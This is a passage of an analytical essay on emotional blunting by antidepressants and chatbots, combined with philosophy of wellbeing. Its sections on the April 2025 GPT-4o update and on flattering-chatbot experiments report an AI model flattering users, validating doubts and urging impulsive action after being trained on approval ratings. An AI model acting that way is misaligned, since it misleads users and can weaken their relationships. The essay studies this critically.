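In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used software to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional content. An average across all users could therefore look healthy while the few who rely on the chatbot most get worse.

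*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the same two organisations. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. The four main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive or excessive use.

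On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users. But people chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. The average participant used it for only about five minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot.

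If OpenAI had judged the three versions by time spent, the engaging voice would have ranked first. People talked to it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were also less lonely and less dependent than people using text. That comparison could make voice look better than it is, because the voices may have kept people talking longer. If longer conversations are harmful, comparing people with equal use leaves out that harm.

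A company could instead track whether users' messages become more cheerful during a conversation. Suppose a woman begins by typing that she can't stop crying and ends by thanking the chatbot for its help. Her last message could reflect relief or just politeness. Even if she is relieved, the company doesn't learn how she feels the next morning or whether she still phones her sister.

### The GPT-4o update

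OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval can become part of a chatbot's training. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, which works on the same principle as the learning games in the escitalopram experiments. The model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

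The weight given to user approval can determine whether training rewards candor or flattery. Suppose a user asks whether to quit his job and put his savings into a candle business. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward and quality the rest, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. The flattering answer comes out ahead once approval counts for more than about 29%, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

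In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This tendency to agree with people or flatter them too much is called sycophancy.

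Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The release was complete on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

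The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If flattery gets more approval, a model trained on approval will also do well when tested on it. The expert testers were useful because they considered more than approval. The CO-MED rule had a similar weakness to the user test, since a blunted patient's depression score could lead to a higher dose and also make that dose look necessary.

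It's less clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, but its account includes no test of the update without the thumbs data. It also said the data was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that including any thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

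In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who asks for advice about a candle business can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading the answer, but may not find out for a year whether the advice was good. A company could ask users again later, but it would get far fewer answers and would have to wait for them.

### Flattering and neutral assistants

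The GPT-4o update was not an experiment, so it can't show how flattery affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery was. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of them that they weren't at fault. This figure may not hold for newer models.

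In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The main reason to worry about using approval as a training signal is that people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to repair their relationships.

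However, the effect could have come partly from the non-flattering chatbot. In a related experiment with invented conflicts, the non-flattering answers agreed with the forum that the person had behaved badly. Criticism may have made people more willing to apologise, even if flattery had no effect. Both experiments also measured people's intentions, not whether they apologised.

Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with the first problem by adding a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Between January and April 2026, they ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. Some had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and others used no chatbot. The suggested topics involved choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery could do harm.

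People who used the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than people who used the neutral one, and felt more understood by the chatbot. But their general emotional wellbeing was no better, and they didn't feel more understood by other people. A company that measured only how users felt at the end of each chat would have counted the flattering version as a success.

The flattering chatbot also seems to have made people less satisfied with the time they spent with friends and family. They rated that time 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for people who used the neutral chatbot, though the two groups spent similar amounts of time with others. People felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 with the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues think that friends became less satisfying because people felt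 almost as well understood by the chatbot.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot, not how understood people felt, so the statistical link between feeling understood and satisfaction could have another cause. The flattering chatbot's advice was also more self-focused, so someone who followed it might have behaved worse with their friends and had worse evenings as a result. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) also points out that the study mainly compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one, even though it had a group without AI. The difference may have arisen because flattery lowered people's satisfaction or because neutral advice raised it.

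In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. Those people said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Users can also push a chatbot towards flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic analysis of how people ask its model Claude for guidance, which found that flattery was most common in relationship advice. Letting people choose a chatbot's personality therefore probably won't solve the problem.

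### What OpenAI wants its models to aim for

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. The reward signals still produced a model that violated that rule.

OpenAI has since rewritten the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). Making users feel good isn't one of them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on. Users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it shouldn't take a side just because it thinks they want to hear it.

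*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't anticipate. A model that privately decides what someone really wants is paternalistic, because it replaces their judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that they may regret it and help them think again, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. On this question OpenAI is closer to Lone Frank, who thought people were experts on their own mood, than to the neurologist in Tübingen who refused to raise his patient's voltage.

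This is a better aim than approval, but it's hard to apply. Suppose a man whose wife died a month ago asks a chatbot to take his mind off her every evening. That may be what he needs, or it may help him avoid his grief and his friends. His wishes are clear, but the chatbot can't easily tell whether following them would help him. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI treated passages about kindness and loving humanity as matters of style and removed them.

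Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook, called the Model Spec. OpenAI is trying new training methods to teach the values and plans to publish results later. Until then, the Model Spec shows what the company wants, but not how its models treat someone who is lonely or grieving. Other developers have published similar documents. Microsoft released its own in September 2026, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and less on rules.

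### Rewarding wellbeing directly

If approval is a poor proxy for wellbeing, developers could try to reward wellbeing itself. Ruan and colleagues propose measuring flourishing in six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. An AI system's reward would then be:

reward = α × (profit, engagement or output) + β × flourishing

Here α and β determine how much each part counts. Ruan and colleagues think flourishing should become the main part as AI makes the economy more abundant.

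Ruan and colleagues calculate flourishing as a weighted sum of the six dimensions, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another, much as worse sleep could hide reduced sadness in a total depression score. To guard against this, they propose that an AI system should pass only if no dimension falls below an agreed minimum, no group suffers an unacceptable loss, and the result holds up under different weights and measures. They imagine a company where AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it.

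The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which they cite, uses a geometric mean for the same purpose. A model that scores 90 on six of the seven dimensions and 10 on the seventh has an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66. However, the benchmark scores what a model writes and doesn't measure how it affects the people who read it.

These safeguards could still miss emotional blunting, because they compare dimensions and blunting happens within one of them. Ruan and colleagues' emotional dimension includes both happiness and distress. Suppose a developer scores it as the average of happiness and freedom from distress, each out of 10, and an AI system makes a woman feel everything less. Her happiness falls from 7 to 5, but her freedom from distress rises from 4 to 7, so her emotional score rises from 5.5 to 6. The score breaches no minimum, and the system gets a higher reward. Setting separate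 minimums for pleasant and unpleasant feelings would catch this case.

In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) support wellbeing as a goal for AI, but they point out that it changes slowly while AI systems can be optimised quickly. They add that designers lack good methods for turning people's descriptions of their lives into numbers a system can use. These problems make quicker measures tempting. Ruan and colleagues want to supplement surveys with data such as sickness absence and use of mental health services, partly because surveys are too slow for most companies. They acknowledge that such figures are ambiguous, since more people may use a service because they feel worse or because it has become easier to reach. A system rewarded for reducing service use could do so by making help harder to find.

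Ruan and colleagues seem undecided about how far to go. They propose putting flourishing into the objectives of AI systems, but they also say that their measure isn't ready to serve as a reward function and shouldn't override people's rights. The cautious position is stronger, because nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial. For now, wellbeing measures would be safer as outcomes in trials, where the system can't be trained to exploit their errors.

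### Has anyone measured blunting caused by AI?

None of these studies measured emotional blunting caused by an AI system. Several measured things that could be related to it:

| Study | Comparison | Length | Pleasant feelings | Contact with others | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot or waiting list | 8 weeks | Not a listed outcome | Not a listed outcome | Not a listed outcome |
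| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, three kinds of topic | 4 weeks | Not a main outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Flattering or non-flattering chatbot | One conversation | No | Only willingness to repair a conflict | Only trust and willingness to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | 3 weeks | Yes | Yes | Only preference for AI advice |

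None of them measured responsiveness either. The closest finding to blunting is the lower satisfaction with friends and family in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. But a person can be disappointed in their friends because a chatbot is more attentive and still feel everything as strongly as before. Blunting should also make people enjoy music or food less and be less upset by bad news. The study found no difference in general emotional wellbeing, which counts against a large loss of pleasant feeling. It is weaker evidence against a loss of responsiveness, which can fall without changing average mood.

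A chatbot also seems less likely than an SSRI to cause blunting, because a drug acts on the brain all day, whereas most people in these studies talked to a chatbot for a few minutes at a time. A chatbot could still weaken feelings indirectly, for instance if someone used it to calm every worry before the worry affected what they did. These experiments were too short to show what happens after a year of daily use.

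Researchers could test it with existing methods. They could randomly assign people to use a supportive chatbot or none for six months and give both groups the ODQ, after rewording the questions that ask about life before an illness. Each evening, participants would also describe the day's best and worst events and rate how strongly they had felt about them. If the chatbot only made friends seem less satisfying, people's reactions to their friends should weaken, but a good meal or a lost wallet should affect them as much as before.

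## Whether less negative feeling makes a life better

Even if a trial proved that a drug or a chatbot had dulled people's feelings, it would still be unclear whether they were worse off. Suppose Ruth has had severe depression for three years. She starts taking an SSRI, and her despair lifts. She sleeps, works and sees her friends, and her depression score puts her in remission. But singing in her choir, which she used to love, is now only mildly pleasant. When her brother dies, she organises the funeral, comforts his children and feels almost nothing. Assume that the drug caused this blunting and that it doesn't distress her.

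Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life is going for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral value, since giving money away may be morally good without being good for the giver. Most theories hold that wellbeing consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge.

On all of these theories, Ruth is much better off than she was in severe depression. She has far less pain, which she wanted to end, and she can do more of what she cares about. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, argue that most people with severe depression can make their own decisions but may be unable to act on them when acting takes effort. While Ruth was ill, she might have decided to visit her brother and then been unable to get out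 of bed. So doubts about blunting are not a reason to leave severe depression untreated. The theories disagree only when we compare her with a fully recovered Ruth, who would love the choir again and be heartbroken about her brother.

### Pleasure and suffering

According to hedonism, a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. Suppose we could score Ruth's average day in this way:

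| Ruth's condition | Pleasure | Pain | Pleasure minus pain | Pleasure minus three times pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | 1 | 8 | −7 | −23 |
| Remission with blunting | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Full recovery, ordinary year | 6 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Full recovery, year of her brother's death | 5 | 7 | −2 | −16 |

In an ordinary year, blunting leaves Ruth 2 points a day worse off because it takes away more pleasure than pain, but in the year her brother dies, it leaves her 3 points better off. A hedonist has no reason to regret her lack of grief in itself, since grief is painful. But they can regret her lack of joy even if she never misses it, because the pleasure would have made her life better.

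Simple hedonism also has an odd consequence, which philosophers illustrate with an oyster that feels only faint pleasure. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life must be better than eighty years of rich human life. With the figures above, 90 blunted years are worth as much as 30 years of full feeling. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures are better in kind, as people who know both kinds can tell. On his view, Ruth's loss could be greater than the figure in the table if blunting has taken the joy of singing and left the pleasure of a hot bath.

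Some people think suffering matters more than pleasure. In the last column, pain has three times the weight of pleasure, and the blunted life scores higher even in an ordinary year. With these figures, it moves ahead once pain has more than twice the weight of pleasure, but nobody knows how to measure the right weight. If only suffering counted, a dreamless sleep would be better than any of these lives, which is hard to believe.

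A more moderate view is that relieving suffering is more urgent than increasing the happiness of people who are already doing well. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for this in the 1940s, but his claim was about what we owe one another. It implies that a doctor should help a severely depressed stranger before helping Ruth enjoy singing again, but not that Ruth is better off without the joy.

### Wants and satisfaction

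On a desire theory, Ruth's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Blunting complicates this because it can remove wants as well as satisfy them. If Ruth no longer wants to sing, missing choir practice doesn't deprive her of anything she wants.

Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug suggests that adding up satisfied desires is the wrong way to measure how good a life is. The drug gives no pleasure, but anyone who starts taking it craves it every morning and suffers without it. An addict with a free, endless supply would satisfy a strong desire every day, but that doesn't seem like a reason to start. If adding desires that are easy to satisfy doesn't improve a life, removing hard ones may not improve it either.

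Some desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. If Ruth has always wanted to be someone who mourns the people she loves, blunting frustrates an important desire. If she wants above all never to be depressed again, and the drug protects her, she may be willing to accept feeling flat.

Ruth's satisfaction with her life is a less reliable guide. She might rate her life 8 out of 10 mostly because she is comparing it with three years of depression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) points out that people with the same values can reasonably set different standards for a good enough life. The same person might be satisfied after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being wrong either time.

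### Happiness as an emotional condition

The philosopher Daniel Haybron thinks happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, roughly the opposite of depression and anxiety. In his theory, it includes joy, energy and absorption in what one is doing, and a sense of calm and confidence. Ruth has the calm but has lost most of the rest.

In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) argues that happiness also depends on how someone is disposed to feel. A depressed man who laughs at a party is still depressed, because he is prone to slide back into a low mood. Similarly, happy people remain disposed to respond well to the things in their lives even when nothing much is happening. On this theory, Ruth is less happy because she responds less to good things, even in a quiet week when her mood is the same as anyone else's.

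Haybron compares a person's emotional condition to the alert level of a security robot, which reflects how things stand in relation to its job. If someone turned down the robot's sensors, its alert level would stay low during a burglary. Ruth's calm could be misleading in the same way, because it no longer depends much on how her life is going.

Happiness in this sense is a state of mind, and wellbeing may involve more than that. Haybron (2008) argues in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing* that wellbeing consists in fulfilling one's nature, and that authentic happiness is part of this. On his theory, Ruth's missing joy is clearly a loss. Her missing grief is harder to judge, because grief is a kind of unhappiness.

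### Goods on a list

Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people even if they don't enjoy or want them. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list has five items: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Ruth has lost much of her positive emotion and engagement, but she still has a job and friends. On a strict list theory, her friendships may be as good for her as ever, even if she hardly enjoys them. Critics find it elitist to say that something can benefit people who neither like it nor want it.

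Hybrid theories avoid that objection by counting a good only when the person enjoys or wants it. On such a theory, blunting could harm Ruth in two ways. She loses the pleasure of seeing her friends, and her friendships then contribute less to her well-being. A list theorist could also count appropriate emotional responses to events as a good. Ruth's inability to grieve would then be a loss in itself, but the theorist would have to argue for including that good.

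### The argument from fitting grief

The argument has three premises:

1. Some sadness is a correct response to a real loss.
2. Responding to losses in this way is part of caring about someone.
3. Caring about people is good for the person who cares, even if they wouldn't notice its absence.

If all three are true, a drug that takes away Ruth's grief costs her something even if she never feels the cost.

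Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, defends the first premise. He thinks we have reasons to feel certain things, just as we have reasons to believe certain things. One objection is that people can't choose their feelings. But they can't choose their beliefs either, and beliefs can still be right or wrong. Another objection is that feelings matter only because they lead to useful behaviour. Kahane replies that someone about to die may have good reason to feel regret or affection even if the feeling won't change what they do.

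In their 2007 book *The Loss of Sadness*, Allan Horwitz and Jerome Wakefield argued that people evolved to become sad after losses such as a death, a divorce or the end of a job. In their view, this sadness is normal if it is in proportion to the loss and fades as people adjust or their situation improves. It is a disorder when the mechanism that produces it fails, for instance when someone is miserable for no reason. They objected to diagnosing depression by counting symptoms with little regard to what has happened in a person's life. They thought the diagnostic manual's exception for bereavement, since removed, should also cover other serious losses.

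But a response can be natural without being worth keeping. Sadness might have helped our ancestors attract support or give up on hopeless goals, but may do little for us now. Kahane's view avoids this problem because he thinks calling someone depressed is primarily a judgement about whether their feelings fit their situation. An unusual brain could in principle make someone respond better to what happens.

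His standard is hard to apply because nobody can say how much grief is right. In a hearing recorded in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Happiness and Sadness* (2002), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described Greek villages where widows wore black through a long period of mourning, supported by their neighbours. Some recovered well before it ended and became restless and grumpy. It would be odd to insist that they had loved their husbands less. The first premise is plausible if it means that some grief is appropriate, but Ruth can't use it to work out how much.

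At the same hearing, Gilbert Meilaender, a member of the Council, gave an example that supports the second premise. He asked Kramer to imagine dying and then learning that his wife had simply carried on as before. "Would you think yourself to have been loved?" Kramer agreed that this was the right question, but he imagined a future in which people love freely, without the pain of loss to guarantee their attachment. He also thought a widow on a drug could think about her husband as often as she liked without being forced to.

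Meilaender's example is persuasive partly because a widow's cheerfulness is evidence that she never loved her husband. The drug could explain Ruth's lack of grief, so it is weak evidence about how much she loved her brother. The second premise needs the stronger claim that grief is part of love, not just a sign of it. That seems right over a long period but wrong over a short one. A sedative on the day of the funeral wouldn't end Ruth's love for her brother. But if nothing that happened to anyone affected her for ten years, it would be fair to say that she cared less, even if she remembered every birthday.

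The third premise is the weakest, because Ruth may have good reason to grieve and yet be no worse off if she doesn't. Perhaps she owes her brother grief, and not grieving would be a moral failing or bad in general without being bad for her. Kahane leaves open whether fitting feelings add to a person's wellbeing. A hedonist would reject the premise unless caring brought Ruth more pleasure than pain.

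Kahane doesn't think the argument is a persuasive objection to drugs that improve mood. He would rather people responded directly to their losses, but he thinks someone too inhibited to grieve would do better to bring grief on artificially than not to grieve at all. He also accepts that we should relieve excessive grief, and that some suffering may be severe enough that relief should come first. So Ruth could accept the whole argument and still stay on the drug because the risk of another depression is worse than losing her grief.

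### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument that a life can feel fine and still lack something. You could plug into the machine for life and seem to write a great novel or bring about world peace, without knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have experiences.

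Hedonists can reply that our reluctance doesn't show that anything besides pleasure matters. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in a game or a book. If so, it makes sense for us to value real achievements for their own sake, even if their only benefit is the pleasure they bring. Hedonists can also reply that writing a novel is a different experience from only seeming to write one, even if the two feel identical. But if outside facts can change an experience without our noticing, they could presumably also directly affect how good a life is, which hedonists deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing therefore considers the debate unresolved and objects to dismissing hedonism because of this one example.

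Ruth's situation is also quite different from that of someone in the machine, who has strong feelings about things that aren't happening. Ruth knows exactly what has happened and feels little about it. Kahane compares the two because both have lost touch with what matters. That comparison is reasonable, but the machine example supports only the general claim that wellbeing depends on more than how life feels. Even if Nozick is right that reality matters, we would need a further argument to show that Ruth has to feel grief as well as know the truth.

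### Feeling like oneself on a drug

Another common worry is that a drug makes people less authentic. *Listening to Prozac* (Kramer, 1993) complicated this worry by describing patients who felt more like themselves on the drug than they ever had. Kramer told the Council that psychotherapists have long tried to make melancholy people more cheerful, and few people object to that goal. If the goal is acceptable, the objection to drugs has to be about the means. Kramer also suspects that we romanticise melancholy, since people ask whether Prozac would have spoiled van Gogh's art but nobody objects to treating a writer's syphilis.

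The bioethicist Carl Elliott, the next speaker at the President's Council on Bioethics, gave less weight to patients' reports that they feel like themselves, because bodybuilders on steroids and people who have surgery to stop blushing say much the same. His deeper objection is that inner wellbeing can't show whether a feeling is appropriate. He used the novelist Walker Percy's example of two men in a New Jersey suburb who both have rewarding jobs and good relationships. One feels at home and the other feels homeless. The man who feels at home would do better on the Beck inventory, but if their way of life is empty, the other man may understand it better.

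In *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), David DeGrazia rejects the idea that people have a fixed self to discover and argues that they can be true to themselves while changing who they are. Huang (2015) also thinks Elliott's argument about identity has problems that are hard to solve. If Ruth had decided to become less vulnerable to loss, as the Stoics tried to do, her calm could be an authentic part of the person she chose to be. But she chose only to get rid of her despair, and the flatness came with it. DeGrazia's view would justify the flatness only if she came to endorse it.

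Kramer's defence of mood-lifting drugs doesn't cover Ruth either. He was thinking of a drug that moves people from one normal state to another, and he deliberately excluded apathy as a side effect. The Prozac debate was mostly about people who became more confident and sociable, so someone could answer Elliott well without defending blunting.

A drug can also change how people understand their earlier feelings. *Losing Meaning* (Leuenberger, 2021) discusses Sam, one of Kramer's patients, who became less abrasive and lost his interest in pornography on Prozac. Sam saw this as a loss, because a style he had defended for years now seemed like part of an illness. Leuenberger argues that explaining a feeling by brain chemistry can take away its personal meaning. This can be a relief, as when someone realises they were angry only because they were hungry. But Ruth might wonder whether her grief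 for her mother years earlier was also just chemistry.

### Raising the whole range of feeling

The philosopher David Pearce thinks people shouldn't have to choose between suffering and flatness. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, he proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering and replace it with gradients of bliss. People's feelings would still rise and fall with events, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

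Suppose Ruth's feelings used to range from −8 on her worst day to +8 on her best. Halving her responsiveness would narrow that range to −4 to +4. Raising every feeling by 10 points instead would make her worst day +2 and her best +18. The difference between them would still be 16 points, so her feelings would still reflect that her brother's death was far worse than missing a bus.

Pearce's proposal therefore avoids the main problem with blunting, but it's less clear that it would preserve grief. Kahane thinks we should feel bad about bad things, and feeling less good than usual isn't the same. A defender of Pearce could reply that only the size of the drop in mood matters, and that Ruth's mood would drop a lot when her brother died. That reply is convincing for a lost wallet but less so for a brother, because someone who enjoys the funeral, even slightly, doesn't seem to be mourning.

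No existing treatment does what Pearce wants. That would require raising people's usual level of happiness, which twin studies estimate is about 50% heritable. A heritable trait can still change. Height is more heritable than happiness, yet Dutch men are on average eight inches taller than they were 150 years ago. Walker (2011) argues in *Happy-people-pills for all* that we have a moral duty to develop drugs that make people in the normal range happier. He suggests testing antidepressants for this purpose. Such a trial would need to measure emotional responsiveness as well as mood, because people with blunted emotions could otherwise appear content.

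### Judging blunting from the inside

Ruth says she is fine and doesn't want to change anything, but her opinion may not settle whether her life is better. Someone who cares less about everything may also care less about having lost the ability to care, so her approval could be either a reasonable judgement about the drug or one of its effects.

The example of the orphan monk raises a similar problem. He has lived in a monastery since childhood, and when someone offers him work outside as a cook or gardener, he stays because he can't imagine any other life. He gets what he wants, but he might have been happier outside. Ruth used to feel more, so she knows more about the alternative than he does. But she may remember that she loved singing without being able to imagine what that was like.

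A desire theorist could ask what Ruth would want if she knew all the facts. But on the version of this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she benefits only from getting things she actually wants. If she no longer wants to grieve, getting her grief back wouldn't satisfy any desire she has, even if a fully informed Ruth would want it.

Asking Ruth to choose between being able to grieve and avoiding ordinary sadness may be more informative than asking how much she minds losing grief. Suppose that before treatment she rated the importance of being able to grieve at 8 out of 10 and of avoiding ordinary sadness at 6. If the drug halves how much she cares about both, the ratings fall to 4 and 3. A doctor who asked only whether the loss of grief bothered her would hear a weak complaint, but Ruth would still choose being able to grieve. Asking her to choose won't help if the drug has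 also changed which of the two she prefers.

Beeker and colleagues describe an extreme case, a 49-year-old woman with depression who was willing to have electroconvulsive therapy because she had heard that it carried a risk of death of about 1 in 3,000 and hoped it would kill her. They conclude that she couldn't give valid consent, because consent assumes some concern for one's own good. Ruth is far from that state, but her approval would carry less weight if she had stopped caring what happened to her.

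Dismissing what patients say is also dangerous. Beeker and colleagues warn that doctors who test choices for authenticity may reject the ones they disagree with. A serious illness can also change people's values for good reasons, and Ruth may have learned from depression that calm is worth more than she used to think. In Goodwin and colleagues' survey, people with more severe blunting tended to judge it more harshly, which counts against the idea that blunting usually keeps people from seeing it as a problem. However, people who had stopped caring altogether might not have taken the survey.

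Ruth has no neutral position from which to judge. When she was severely depressed, she might have accepted almost any relief, and before she became ill, she didn't know how bad depression could be. Applying Mill's test would mean asking people who have experienced both states, such as patients who have been well on an SSRI and well without it. They would have to answer in one state while remembering the other, but if most gave the same answer in both, that would be strong evidence for that answer.

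Ruth's approval can settle what her doctor should do even if it leaves open whether she is missing something. Her doctor can believe that grief would be good for her and also that nobody should force it on her. The doctor could tell her that some patients miss their sadness after they recover, and offer a gradual dose reduction with a plan in case the depression returns. If she understands this and still prefers to stay as she is, she should keep taking the drug.

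## What goes wrong when a score of negative feeling becomes the target

Ruth's depression score was in the remission range, so a doctor who relied on it alone would never have asked her about grief. The harm from such an omission depends on who uses the score to change the treatment and whether anyone notices the problem in time to stop.

| Case | What people measured | Who or what adjusted the treatment | What changed unmeasured | Who could stop it |
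|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRI under the CO-MED dose rule | Total for nine depressive symptoms | A doctor, every few weeks | Possibly, weaker responses to good and bad events | Patient or doctor |
| Parkinson's patient filmed in the clinic | Negative mood and excitement | Clinicians, by hand | He grabbed an examiner's leg | The clinicians |
| Man in Tübingen | Well-being and anxiety, out of 10 | His neurologist | Nothing known, after a short time at 4 volts | The neurologist |
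| Woman with an electrode for pain | No mood score | The woman herself | She neglected her family and her health | The woman, under pressure from her family |
| Closed-loop implant at UCSF | Gamma activity in the amygdala | The device | Nothing known | The research team |
| GPT-4o update | Several reward signals, including users' ratings | A training process | The model flattered users | OpenAI |

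The Parkinson's patient is the clearest case of a mood score improving while something went badly wrong. Coutinho and colleagues were filming him and changing the settings step by step, so they noticed the problem and reversed it. The woman with the electrode came to more harm, but nobody was using a score to guide her treatment, so her case shows the danger of unlimited self-stimulation more than the danger of bad measures.

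Other people often noticed the problem before the patient did. Stopping treatment can also be harmful. People who quit an SSRI risk a relapse, and Roet and colleagues list increased depression after the battery ran down as an adverse event of ventral capsule and striatum stimulation.

### Four ways to halve a score

A simple model shows how much a score of negative feeling can miss:

feeling = baseline + responsiveness × event value

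Suppose that in one week Tom gets a promotion (+2), has a good dinner with friends (+1), misses a train (−1) and quarrels with his brother (−2). His baseline is 0 and his responsiveness is 1, so his feelings match these values. To get his mean negative feeling, we add the sizes of the two bad feelings and divide by all four events, which gives 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. His mean positive feeling is also 0.75.

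Each of the four changes in this table halves his negative score:

| Change | Feelings after the four events | Mean negative feeling | Mean positive feeling | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2, +1, −1, −2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Halve his responsiveness | +1, +0.5, −0.5, −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Raise his baseline by 0.75 | +2.75, +1.75, −0.25, −1.25 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
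| Halve the bad events | +2, +1, −0.5, −1 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Halve only what he reports of his bad feelings | Reported: +2, +1, −0.5, −1 | 0.375 reported, 0.75 felt | 0.75 | 0.375 reported, 0 felt |

Halving Tom's responsiveness is emotional blunting. Raising his baseline makes him more cheerful whatever happens. Halving the bad events means his life has improved, perhaps because he and his brother have partly made up. In the last row, he feels as bad as before but understates it, perhaps to please whoever is asking.

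Someone who records only negative feeling sees 0.375 for all four treatments. If that number decides which treatment to keep, the choice will depend on which is quickest or cheapest. Reconciling with his brother could take Tom months. A drug might work in weeks, and a charming chatbot could need only one conversation to make him reluctant to complain.

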